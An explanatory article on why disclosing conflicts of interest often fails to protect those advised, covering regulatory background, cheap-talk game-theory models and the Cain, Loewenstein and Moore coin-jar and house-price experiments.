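# Conflict-of-interest disclosure and why it often fails to protect those advised

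## How disclosure is supposed to protect the person advised

A conflict of interest arises when an adviser's own interest competes with the duty to serve the person advised. The adviser, whether a person or an AI system, is the better-informed party who makes a recommendation. The receiver gets the advice and decides what to do with it. The interest is usually money, though *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) adds power and status, and *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, also counts conflicts between two professional duties. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the receiver that the adviser has a conflict, and sometimes how large it is.

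Suppose a woman asks a financial adviser which fund to buy. The adviser recommends a fund whose managers pay the adviser's firm a share of their fees on every sale. A cheaper fund pays the firm nothing. If advisers with no such conflict would have recommended the cheaper fund, the advice is biased, meaning that it differs systematically from theirs. Disclosure here means telling the client, in speech or on a form, that the firm earns money when clients buy the fund. She is then supposed to discount the advice, which means moving her judgment away from it to allow for the bias she suspects.

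Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, say in *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022) that all brokers and investment advisers have at least some conflicts with their retail clients, because some products bring in more revenue than others. Their examples include commissions, sales contests, and meals and travel at conferences that outside companies sponsor.

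A conflict of interest may not change what an adviser recommends. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, treats this as an empirical question and illustrates it with a hypothetical surgeon. The surgeon would recommend an operation to 70% of patients with some condition if no money were at stake, and to 85% if paid a fee for each operation. Of every 85 patients who hear "operate", 70 would have heard it anyway. The chance that the fee produced any one patient's recommendation is therefore 15 in 85, or about 18%, but all 85 patients get the same warning.

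### Why disclosure is the usual remedy

The research on disclosure began after the American corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002. The energy company Enron went bankrupt after overstating its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, errors that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose. The telecoms company WorldCom then filed for an even larger bankruptcy. Audit firms were selling consulting services to the same companies whose books they checked, and by 2000 many earned more from consulting than from auditing. Stock analysts had a similar conflict of interest, since their banks were seeking business from the companies they rated. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its stock a "Buy" or "Strong Buy".

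Disclosure featured heavily in the official response. The SEC had already made audit firms reveal what their clients paid them and for which services, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 devoted a title to further disclosure requirements. Congress eventually barred firms from selling both auditing and consulting to the same client, but according to Cain, only after a long fight in which the accounting firms insisted that disclosure would be adequate.

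Disclosure is attractive partly because it leaves the payments in place. Drug companies, for example, would rather see researchers declare industry money than give it up. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain observe in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* that disclosure appeals across the political spectrum because it acknowledges the problem while requiring little regulation, and it costs less than more thorough remedies. Regulators can pass some of their responsibility on to the public, and the public gets a promise of better information. A warning can also protect the party that has to give it. Cigarette makers have defended themselves in court by pointing to the health labels on their packets. Cain also allows for a less cynical explanation, that most people have not noticed the pitfalls of disclosure.

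There is also a respectable argument for disclosing conflicts rather than removing them, since removing a conflict can leave the client without an adviser. Outside payments often subsidise advice, as Robertson points out, and a client who had to pay the full price might go without. For a client who knows very little, biased advice may be much better than none. Loewenstein and colleagues criticise how disclosure works in practice but still think patients have a right to know what their doctors stand to gain.

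Current US law treats disclosure as a minimum requirement. Under the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the federal rule for stockbrokers, firms must have procedures to "at a minimum disclose" or eliminate every conflict associated with a recommendation. They must also reduce the incentives these conflicts create for individual brokers, and they may not run time-limited sales contests for particular securities. SEC staff say that disclosure alone does not satisfy a firm's duty to act in the client's best interest.

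### Three conditions and a simple model

In principle disclosure protects receivers by two routes. They can discount the advice, and advisers who foresee the discounting have a reason to steer clear of conflicts in the first place. Wherever the conflict remains, the receiver depends on the first route, and Cain sets three conditions for it to work:

1. The receiver must be able to estimate whether, and how far, the conflict has influenced the adviser.
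2. The receiver must be able to correct for that influence.
3. The disclosure must do no harm of its own, or at least none that the receiver leaves uncorrected.

A simple model makes the conditions easier to compare. Write the advice as

advice = true value + bias + error

The true value is what the receiver wants to know. The bias is the part that the conflict adds. The error is everything else the adviser gets wrong; it is as likely to be too high as too low, and averages out to zero over many pieces of advice. A receiver who subtracts a guess at the bias ends up off by

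(bias − guessed bias) + error

Nothing in a conflict disclosure helps with the error, so the whole benefit has to come from making the first term smaller.

In a hypothetical case, an appraiser values an antique at $3,000 when its true value is $2,400, and the whole $600 difference is due to bias. A receiver who knows that such appraisals run $600 too high subtracts that amount and answers $2,400. Another receiver is told only, "I am paid for high estimates." She learns the direction of the bias but not its size. She knows she should go below $3,000, but $2,800, $2,400 and $1,500 all fit what she has heard.

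Knowing only the direction of an appraiser's bias helps the person advised if she discounts the appraisal by less than twice the true bias. Suppose an appraisal of 30 is 6 too high. Any discount between 0 and 12 brings her closer to the true value of 24 than accepting the appraisal would. A discount of 12 gives 18, which is as far off as 30, and a larger discount leaves her further off than if she had trusted the appraisal. The smaller the bias, the narrower the range of discounts that help. If the appraiser resisted the temptation and the bias is zero, any discount makes her estimate worse.

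Some disclosures do not even indicate which way the advice may be biased. Cain reproduces one from the brokerage Charles Schwab, which warned that the firm, its staff and its consultants may have positions in the securities it discusses, and may buy them from customers or sell to them. The firm would want a high price if it held the securities but a low one if it was buying them, so a reader cannot tell which way to adjust. SEC staff now object to "may" where a conflict actually exists, and want firms to state the sources and scale of the pay.

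A client who learns that her adviser earns a 5% commission knows the size of the incentive, but not how much it influenced the recommendation. To work that out, she would need to know how tempting this adviser finds the money and how seriously the adviser takes professional norms, and she would need to understand how incentives distort advice in general. Cain calls this an extraordinarily difficult problem, and the SEC staff concede that the magnitude and effects of some conflicts are hard to convey to a retail investor.

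### Deliberate deception and unintended bias

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think incentives usually distort advice without deliberate corruption. Their typical doctor knows that treatment B pays better than treatment A but sincerely means to put the patient first. The medical evidence is unclear, and after some thought the doctor decides that B looks like the best treatment too. Self-interest affects which facts people look for, which they remember and how they weigh them, mostly without their noticing. Many people, Cain argues, instead picture a corrupt doctor, who knows that A is best for the patient but prescribes B because it pays better. The legal definition covers both kinds of adviser, since it includes any interest that might incline a broker "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that is not disinterested.

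Evidence from finance suggests that sincere bad advice is common. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers typically invested their own money as they told clients to. They traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive, actively managed funds. Their net returns, at about −3% a year, were similar to their clients'. They continued to invest this way after leaving the industry, so they were not doing it to keep up appearances and make sales. This is good evidence against deceit but weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because it does not establish that commissions produced the advisers' beliefs. If the beliefs came from somewhere else, they would not be bias as defined above, and disclosing the advisers' pay would not alert clients to them.

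A receiver trying to estimate an adviser's bias needs to distinguish advisers who lie from those who are biased without lying. If she equates bias with lying, she will usually decide, perhaps rightly, that her adviser is not a liar, and so assume he has no bias. Loewenstein and colleagues report this pattern in medicine, where patients readily believe that conflicts may sway physicians in general but mostly resist the idea that their own physician would be swayed. A receiver may also make the opposite mistake, taking the disclosure as a confession and rejecting advice that was only slightly biased.

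Disclosure is also limited by what the adviser knows. A liar knows the true value and could in principle disclose the gap between it and his advice, but a sincerely biased adviser is unaware of any gap, so a rule can only make him report the payment. His bias is also hard to detect. Cain and Banker stress that slanted advice can still fall within the range of reasonable opinion, in which case the receiver cannot tell afterwards whether the advice was biased or she was unlucky.

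### When the receiver knows the size

Someone other than the adviser might supply the size of the bias. A regulator with enough data could compare what conflicted and unconflicted advisers recommend in similar cases and publish the average difference. Robertson tested online how people use such a figure. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars from small photographs, using advice modelled on an earlier experiment. One group read that the adviser's pay rose with the participant's estimate. A second group also read that advisers paid this way give advice averaging $7.68 higher than advisers who earn more for accuracy. In the model's terms, the second group knew the size of the bias as well as its direction, and needed only to subtract it from the advice.

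On average the number did not help. The second group missed by $6.95 and the first by $6.49, a difference well within chance. These errors are measured from what well-informed advisers with no conflict privately believed. Participants' comments suggest what went wrong. A few had taken off about $7. Others took the figure as proof that the adviser was worthless and ignored the advice, which was a poor choice because people with no adviser missed by $9.76. But the share of participants who did at least as well as the typical person with an unbiased adviser rose from 11% to 21%, a marginally significant result. A published figure seems to help people who adjust the advice by that amount and hurt some of those who treat it as a stronger warning. So Cain's second condition can fail even when the first is largely met.

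This condition was largely but not fully met, because a particular adviser's bias can differ from the average. Suppose half of all appraisers inflate their appraisals by 12 and the other half do not inflate them at all. The published average of 6 is correct, but a client who subtracts 6 is wrong by 6 every time.

The third condition is that disclosure doesn't change the bias. If it does, a correction that the receiver learned from undisclosed conflicts will be out of date. The experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggest that disclosure can change the advice, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) attributes this to strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. In the example of the antique worth 24, the appraiser says 30 without disclosure, and a client who suspects nothing is off by 6. With disclosure the appraiser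 says 33. If the client discounts that by 2, her estimate is 31 and she is off by 7, so the warning has left her worse off even though she heeded it. To be more accurate than she was without disclosure, she has to discount by more than the 3 that disclosure added but by less than 15, which would make her estimate 6 too low.

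## What theory predicts when adviser and receiver are both rational

If disclosure leads an appraiser to raise his figure, an alert client will expect the rise and discount the figure by more. The appraiser can expect that too, and raise the figure again. Economists use models of cheap talk to study where this ends. Cheap talk is any message that costs nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check, which includes an appraiser's opinion but not a verifiable sales record. Both parties in these models are rational in the demanding sense that they pursue their own payoffs, understand each other's incentives and draw the correct conclusions from what they hear.

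*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. It assumes that the receiver knows both the direction and the size of the adviser's conflict, so it describes what happens when a conflict is fully disclosed to a perfectly rational receiver.

### Why a biased adviser can report only a range

Suppose an antique is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000, and only the appraiser knows its value. The client wants her estimate to equal the true value, but the appraiser wants it to be $500 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the client's estimate and the figure that person wanted, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

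The appraiser cannot credibly tell the client an exact value. If she believed whatever figure she heard, he would say $2,900 for an antique worth $2,400. Knowing this, she would subtract $500. He would then say $3,400, she would subtract $1,000, and so on without end, because whatever she subtracts, he gains by adding a little more.

Less precise advice can still be credible. Suppose the appraiser says only "low", "middle" or "high", and both understand these to mean below $1,333, from $1,333 to $4,667, and above that. All values within a range are equally likely, so the client's best estimate is the midpoint: $667, $3,000 or $7,333. For the $2,400 antique, the appraiser wants her to estimate $2,900. Saying "middle" leads her to estimate $3,000, while saying "high" would raise her estimate to more than $4,000 above what he wants, so he tells the truth. This is an equilibrium, meaning that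 neither party gains by changing behaviour while the other's stays the same.

The ranges must widen as values rise. At the boundary between two ranges, the appraiser must be indifferent between the two messages, or he would misreport values close to it. He is indifferent when the figure he wants, the boundary plus the bias, lies halfway between the client's two possible estimates. If the lower range has width v and the upper range has width w, the halfway point is the boundary plus (w − v)/4. So the upper range must be wider than the lower one by four times the bias. Wolitzky (2024) derives the same rule in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course.

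It is convenient to rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and to write b for the bias, here 0.05. (In these models b measures how far above the truth the adviser wants the estimate to be, which need not be how far above the truth his advice is.) If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have widths w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the scale:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w has to be positive, the largest possible N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The receiver's expected loss is then

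1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

At b = 0.05 the adviser can report three ranges, and the expected loss is about 0.016. In the antique example, that is a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of about $1,260. Without advice, the client would guess $5,000, with a typical error of about $2,890. At b = 0.2 there are only two ranges, divided at 0.1, so the adviser can credibly say only whether the antique belongs to the cheapest tenth. The expected loss rises to about 0.061. When b is 0.25 or more, he can convey nothing, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, the same as with no adviser.

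These are the most informative equilibria. Another equilibrium always exists in which the adviser's message is unrelated to what he knows and the receiver ignores it. Neither can do better by changing only his own behavior. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most ranges, and economists usually assume that they coordinate on it.

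The rational client is never misled on average, since her estimates are too high about as much as they are too low. The conflict hurts her by making the advice vague, and disclosure cannot fix that because she already knows everything it could tell her. The vagueness also hurts the adviser. His expected loss is hers plus b², so he too would be better off if he could commit to reporting exact values honestly.

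A more trusting client would do better. If she always adopted the figure the appraiser wanted, she would be $500 too high every time, and her loss would be b², or 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for the client who reasons correctly. But a rational client cannot keep to this policy, because after hearing $2,900 she would rather answer $2,400, and the appraiser knows this.

### When the receiver does not know the bias

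In *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, Madarasz and Li (2008) compared mandatory disclosure with a rule that keeps the adviser's bias private, so the receiver can learn about it only from the advice. In many of the situations they studied, both parties do better without disclosure. The effect is strongest for more biased advisers, whose messages can become more precise when the receiver does not know how biased they are. If advisers lean in different directions, the less biased ones may also communicate more precisely.

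Suppose half of all appraisers work for sellers and want the estimate $500 too high, while the other half work for buyers and want it $500 too low. The client does not know which kind she has hired, and each appraiser names the figure he wants her to adopt. If she hears $2,900, either the antique is worth $2,400 and the appraiser works for sellers, or it is worth $3,400 and he works for buyers. She cannot tell which, and the two equally likely values average $2,900, so it is rational for her to accept the figure, as the trusting client does. Because she accepts it, neither kind of appraiser has a reason to exaggerate beyond the figure he wants her to adopt.

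This fails only near the ends of the scale. No buyer's appraiser would want an estimate above $9,500, so a higher figure would reveal that the appraiser works for the seller. Seller's appraisers therefore say $9,500 for everything worth more than $9,000, and buyer's appraisers say $500 for everything worth less than $1,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias (b) | Ranges when the client knows the bias | Expected loss when she knows it | Expected loss when she knows its size but not its direction |
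|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | none conveyed | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | none conveyed | 0.083 | 0.075 |

In the last two rows, disclosure prevents communication that would otherwise have been possible, which Madarasz and Li found can happen. The advantage of hiding the direction grows until b reaches 0.25, then shrinks to zero at b = 0.5.

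The brokerage warning in the previous section therefore seems less foolish. Readers could not tell from it whether the firm wanted a high or low price. Stating the firm's position precisely would have told them which way to adjust, but would also have given the firm a reason to exaggerate.

Madarasz and Li's result is one of several in which advice improves when the receiver knows less about the adviser or the channel is less reliable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds random transmission errors to Sobel and Crawford's model. With b = 0.1, garbling one message in 126 lowers the receiver's expected loss from 37/1200 to 36/1200. A receiver who allows for errors reacts less strongly to a report of a low value, so her estimate is closer to what an upward-biased adviser wants, and he is willing to reveal more. The gain is about 3%, far smaller than the gain from hiding the direction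 of the bias.

### How far the result extends

The appraisers' biases cancel because both directions are equally likely. If one direction is more likely, the client has an average bias to discount, and the gaps between her possible estimates again grow along the scale. If three in four appraisers work for sellers and b is 0.1, the average bias is 0.05 upwards. Away from the ends of the scale, each gap is then 0.2 wider than the one below it, just as with a known bias of 0.05.

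Most of the conflicts that disclosure rules cover bias advice in one direction. A surgeon who earns a fee per operation gains from operating, and a broker on commission gains from selling. Secrecy can hide only the size of such a bias. Suppose half of all advisers have an upward bias of 0.05 and the other half an upward bias of 0.25. With disclosure, the mildly biased advisers can report which of three ranges the truth lies in, the strongly biased ones can convey nothing, and the average loss is about 0.050. Without disclosure, there is an equilibrium with two messages in which the loss from strongly biased advisers falls from 0.083 to 0.060 and the loss from mildly biased advisers doubles from 0.016 to 0.032, for an average of 0.046. Secrecy still helps slightly, but it does so by making the more conflicted advisers more credible, because receivers can't tell them from the less conflicted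 ones. A regulator who also wanted to reward firms for reducing conflicts might reasonably prefer disclosure.

The result can also reverse when the receiver can check what she hears. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) replaces cheap talk with evidence that an adviser can withhold but not falsify. In its example, a solar-panel salesperson may favour leasing or buying, depending on his commission, and may not know the relevant facts. A homeowner who does not know which he favours treats his silence as fairly neutral, but one who knows that he wants a high estimate suspects him of hiding a low value.

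Her suspicion pushes an informed salesperson to reveal more. But when a salesperson is silent because he knows nothing, her suspicion now moves her estimate in the wrong direction. Li and Liu find that disclosure hurts when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed, and helps otherwise. With a bias of 0.2 in either direction and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure raises the expected loss from about 0.052 to 0.056 if the adviser is 50% likely to be informed. If he is 90% likely to be informed, disclosure lowers the loss from about 0.028 to 0.019.

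Madarasz and Li assumed that the adviser always knows the true value. Under the same assumption, disclosure benefits the receiver in Li and Liu's model. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends heavily on whether clients can verify what advisers tell them. In practice, this may matter more than the exact size of the conflict. Law and professional discipline can deter some lies, but they do less to constrain a judgment such as "this fund suits you".

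### Stock analysts

Honest advisers have a different problem when receivers cannot tell them from conflicted ones. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models investors who are unsure whether an analyst's incentives match their own or push towards favourable reports. Any such uncertainty prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. Coarse ratings like those brokerages use emerge in equilibrium, so a short list of ratings may result from this uncertainty rather than from a wish to make reports easier to read.

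Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly convey bad news but never good news. Investors can trust a very low valuation because a conflicted analyst would not want them to believe it. A high valuation could come from an honest or a conflicted analyst, so investors discount it even when it is honest. Disclosure would let investors believe the honest analyst completely, but an analyst whose conflict it reveals may no longer be able to convey what he could when investors were unsure whether he was conflicted.

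The "Buy" ratings on Enron's stock shortly before its bankruptcy are partly consistent with this theory. Rational investors who suspected the banks' motives would have learned little from those ratings, but would not have been fooled by them. To explain how biased ratings can systematically mislead investors, a model must include at least some investors who do not discount the ratings enough.

Uncertainty about bias can also make it harder for an adviser to earn trust over time. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, modelled an expert who gives advice repeatedly while gradually learning more. Citizens suspect bias if the advice stays the same, but if it changes, they suspect that the expert knew little at first. Madarasz and Li's case for keeping a bias private does not account for this problem, which also affects unbiased experts.

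### If advisers have scruples and receivers make mistakes

The advisers in Sobel and Crawford's model are purely selfish and lose nothing by lying. Robertson's coin-jar experiment gives some reason to doubt that real advisers are like this. A purely selfish adviser whose pay rises with the participant's estimate would send whichever message produced the highest estimate, and a rational receiver would learn nothing from it. Yet participants with an adviser paid this way made smaller errors than those with no adviser. The advice, modelled on an earlier experiment, was inflated but still informative, which suggests that the earlier advisers cared about something besides money.

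Economists can model an adviser's scruples as a cost of lying. As Blume and colleagues report, Navin Kartik and co-authors showed in 2007 that if lying is costly, or if some receivers are credulous, advice can reveal the truth fully, provided that the scale of possible values has no upper limit. Advisers inflate their claims, but the receiver can work out the true value from the inflated one. This is closer to the simple model in the previous section, where advice equals the true value plus a bias. Disclosure can also do harm in this model. If disclosing the conflict makes lying feel more acceptable, an effect known as moral licensing, the cost of lying falls and the adviser inflates more.

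An adviser who is biased without knowing it fits the cheap-talk model even less well. He does not plan his message around the client's discounting, because he thinks he is telling the truth. If he sincerely overvalues every antique by $500, a client who knows this can subtract $500 and recover the exact value. The adviser will not respond by adding another $500. For such conflicts, accurate information about the size of the bias, if somebody else can measure it, could be far more useful than Crawford and Sobel's ranges suggest.

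The assumption about receivers is at least as doubtful. They have to know what the adviser wants, work out how he would speak given what he expects them to believe, and adjust by exactly the right amount. Robertson's participants often failed at the much easier task of subtracting a number he had given them, and people in other experiments discount too little or erratically. How much they lose depends on what the adviser wants. A credulous client loses little to an appraiser who wants her estimate to be $500 too high and no higher, but she can lose a great deal to one whose pay keeps rising with her estimate, because then only his scruples and her disbelief limit how much he exaggerates.

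## The coin-jar and house-price experiments

Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure on this more dangerous kind of conflict, in which the adviser earns more when the receiver's estimate is higher. They ran two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, one with jars of coins (published in 2005) and one with house prices (published in 2011). In both, advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, and receivers earned less. The evidence is stronger for the advisers' exaggeration than for the receivers' lower earnings.

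### How the coin-jar experiment worked

The participants were 147 undergraduates, who came to the laboratory in groups of six to ten. The experimenters randomly assigned 67 of them to be advisers and 80 to be receivers, and everyone kept the same role for six rounds. In each round the receivers estimated the value of a jar of coins. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16.

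Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that its value lay between $10 and $30. Receivers knew that advisers had a range, but not what it was, and they saw the jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away, as an experimenter carried it across the room. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a sheet, and the experimenter shuffled the sheets and handed one to each receiver. If there were more receivers than advisers, two receivers got copies of the same sheet. Because of the shuffling, a receiver could hear from a different adviser every round, so advisers had little reason to build a reputation.

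A receiver earned $5.00 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value. She lost 50 cents of pay for each further 50 cents of error, and earned nothing if she was off by more than $5. Advisers with aligned pay earned money on the same scale for the accuracy of the receiver's estimate. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned nothing unless her estimate was at least 50 cents too high. Their pay then rose with her overestimate, from $1.00 to a maximum of $5.50 when she was more than $5 too high.

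One jar held $24.00. A receiver who answered $24.30 earned $5.00, and her conflicted adviser got nothing. If she answered $26.30, she earned $3.00 and he earned $3.40. If she answered $30, she got nothing and he got $5.50. At the end of the session, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid everyone for that round, on top of a fixed $7.50.

There were three groups. In the aligned-pay group, the receiver's sheet had a note that the adviser's pay depended on the receiver's accuracy. In the disclosed-conflict group, the note read that "the advisor is paid based on how high the estimator is" in valuing the jar. It was in bold, underlined, 14-point type directly below the suggested value, so receivers could hardly have missed it. It gave the direction of the adviser's incentive but not how far that incentive might have distorted the advice. The undisclosed-conflict group saw no note.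 Robertson points out that advisers knew in advance whether the receiver would see one.

After giving advice, each adviser wrote down a private estimate of the jar's value and could earn up to $2.00 for its accuracy. This let the experimenters separate exaggeration from honest error. An adviser who privately thinks a jar is worth $17 but suggests $24 has inflated the advice by $7, whatever the jar is really worth.

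### What advisers and receivers did

The table below shows the results from Cain's dissertation. The last column compares the two groups with a conflict, giving the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if disclosure had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that chance is below .05.

| Average | Aligned pay | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict | p-value for disclosure |
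|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 | .71 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 | below .05 |
| Advice minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 | below .05 |
| Receiver's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 | .19 |
| Gap between advice and receiver's estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 | .11 |
| Receiver's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 | below .01 |
| Receiver's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 | .052 |
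| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 | .07 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers inflated their advice. Their private estimates barely changed, so they knew they were exaggerating. With or without disclosure, conflicted advisers privately valued the jars at over a dollar more than advisers with aligned pay did. Cain suggests that some had started to believe their own advice, but this difference was not significant (p = .18).

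Receivers responded to the warning. With disclosure, average advice was $4.00 higher but the average estimate was only $1.33 higher, so receivers removed about two-thirds of what disclosure had added. The increase in receivers' errors was statistically significant, but the increases in their estimates and in the gap between advice and estimate were not.

Receivers who got the disclosure gave a mean estimate of $18.14, almost exactly the jars' mean value of $18.16. But overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average, and a receiver who is $6 too low on one jar and $6 too high on the next earns nothing on either. With disclosure, advice varied more from one adviser to another, as did the gap between advice and estimate. The extra error in this experiment therefore came more from inconsistency than from estimates that were too high overall.

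The near-perfect average is also partly an accident of which jars were used. Even advisers with no reason to exaggerate undervalued four of the six. They put the most valuable jar, worth $27.06, at $18.39. An adviser who believed that figure and added $7.10 would suggest $25.49, just $1.57 below the true value. A receiver who sensibly discounted that suggestion would move away from the right answer. Receivers also seem to have lost nothing from an undisclosed conflict, compared with aligned pay, because the inflation made up for a general tendency to guess too low.

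To get round this problem, Cain also measured errors against what advisers with aligned pay privately believed each jar was worth. The average error was then $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. Receivers' pay, recalculated in the same way, would have been $2.42, $1.89 and $1.42. By this measure, the conflict increased errors and reduced receivers' pay, and disclosing it made both worse, with both effects of disclosure significant. These figures help show how the advice would have worked with jars that people could value properly, but they are hypothetical, since the experimenters paid receivers according to the real contents.

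Cain excluded two suggestions, $0.01 and $4,000, both from the same adviser in the disclosed-conflict group. Including them would have more than doubled that group's average advice, so their removal did not create the effect. The highest remaining suggestion was $96, although every adviser knew that no jar held more than $30.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether receivers would learn with time. In the last three rounds, after everyone had answered, the experimenter announced the jar's true value and showed each adviser the receiver's estimate. Receivers earned $1.64 a round without this feedback and $1.35 with it, while advisers earned $1.61 and $1.75, but neither change was significant. Because feedback always came after three rounds without it, its effect cannot be separated from that of experience. Cain acknowledges that receivers might have learned over many more rounds.

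The groups were small, with 21 to 27 people in each role. Receivers in the same session used sheets from only three to five advisers, so one heavily biased adviser could affect several of them. The statistical tests treat receivers as independent, which probably makes the results for receivers look a little more certain than they are.

Extracts from the published article, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, match the dissertation on the jar values, the wording of the notes and the timing of the feedback. Robertson's summary of the published findings gives the same pattern of results. Loewenstein and colleagues later recalled the coin-jar disclosures as handwritten, but according to the dissertation, only those in the house-price experiment were.

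### House prices

The second experiment dealt with several of these weaknesses. Its 261 participants, 126 advisers and 135 receivers, estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. They had much more information than a glimpse of a jar provides. Each receiver got a photograph of the house, a map and details such as its age, floor area and number of bedrooms, and could study them for as long as she liked. Advisers also got the house's tax-assessed value and the prices and assessments of similar houses nearby.

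One of the houses, built in 1924, had four bedrooms and a tax assessment of $238,200. Two comparable houses had sold for $179,000 and $215,000. Advisers with aligned pay valued it at about $220,400 on average, but it had sold for $200,384. These advisers overvalued three of the four houses and undervalued the cheapest. Because honest advice was too high on average, discounting inflated advice would usually bring a receiver closer to the truth, which it often had not done with the jars.

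Each receiver had the same adviser for all four rounds. At the start of rounds three and four, everyone learned the previous house's sale price, and each adviser saw the receiver's estimate of it. An adviser who wanted to be believed in round four therefore had some reason not to exaggerate wildly in round two.

Advisers also had to write the disclosure by hand under their suggested price. Those with a conflict wrote, "I am required to inform you that I am paid based on how high" the receiver's estimate was relative to the sale price. This made the conflict hard to overlook, and the receiver learned of it from the adviser personally.

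Receivers earned $5.00 for an estimate within $2,500 of the sale price. The payment fell in ten steps to nothing for estimates more than $25,000 off. Conflicted advisers earned $1.00 once the receiver's estimate was $5,000 too high, rising to $5.50 once it was $50,000 too high. These increases grew larger towards the top, whereas in the coin experiment they had grown smaller.

Cain also added a fourth group, in which advisers had aligned pay but did not disclose it.

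| Average | Aligned pay, undisclosed | Aligned pay, disclosed | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $200,529 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Advice | $204,331 | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Advice minus private estimate | $1,142 | $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Amount the receiver took off | $614 | $805 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
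| Receiver's estimate | $202,529 | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Receiver's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Adviser's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

Disclosing aligned pay made no significant difference to anything Cain measured, so merely writing a statement about pay probably wasn't what changed advisers' behaviour. But these groups had only 23 to 31 people per role, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

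Disclosing a conflict raised advisers' average suggested price by about $19,000. This happened in every round, including those in which the adviser had a record to protect. Advisers' private estimates were nearly identical in all four groups, so there is no sign that they had convinced themselves that the houses were worth more. They thought the houses were worth about $204,000 and suggested about $255,000 to the receivers.

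### How receivers discounted more and did worse

This time, receivers discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, by $25,609 compared with $11,216 when they didn't. Their estimates were still less accurate on average.

The houses sold for about $190,400 on average. Without disclosure, the advice that reached receivers averaged about $232,400, or $42,000 too high. This average differs slightly from the one in the table, mainly because some advisers' sheets went to two receivers. Receivers subtracted about $11,200, or 27% of the excess, so their estimates were still $30,800 too high. With disclosure, the advice averaged about $255,200, or $64,800 too high. Receivers subtracted $25,600, or 40% of the excess, but their estimates were still $39,200 too high.

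The warning had made receivers more sceptical, whether measured in dollars or as a share of the excess, but the advice had risen by more than their discount had. Just to do as well as receivers who had no warning, they needed to take off about $34,000, roughly three times what those receivers took off. Of that, $22,800 would have cancelled the exaggeration that came with the disclosure, and the rest would have matched the unwarned receivers' ordinary caution. A receiver has no obvious way of knowing about the $22,800, because she never sees what her adviser would have said without the disclosure.

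The evidence for one step in this chain of events is weak. Advice and discounting both rose significantly, but the resulting $8,400 rise in estimates was not significant (p = .23). Receivers' estimates also varied more with disclosure, but not significantly (p = .31). Cain attributes the significant fall in receivers' pay to these two effects combined. That explanation is reasonable, but the data do not establish either effect separately. The advisers' gain, from $2.67 to $2.98, could also easily be chance (p = .33).

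Pay is a crude measure of receivers' errors. Anyone who missed by more than $25,000 earned nothing, whether the miss was $26,000 or $100,000, and in both conflict groups the average estimate was off by more than $25,000. The fall from $1.37 to $0.87 therefore mostly reflects how often receivers got reasonably close. Cain considers whether the pay schedule might have produced the loss in the coin-jar experiment, and points to the house-price experiment as a check with a different schedule. It is only a partial check, because receivers' pay fell in ten equal steps in both experiments and only the conflicted advisers' schedule changed shape.

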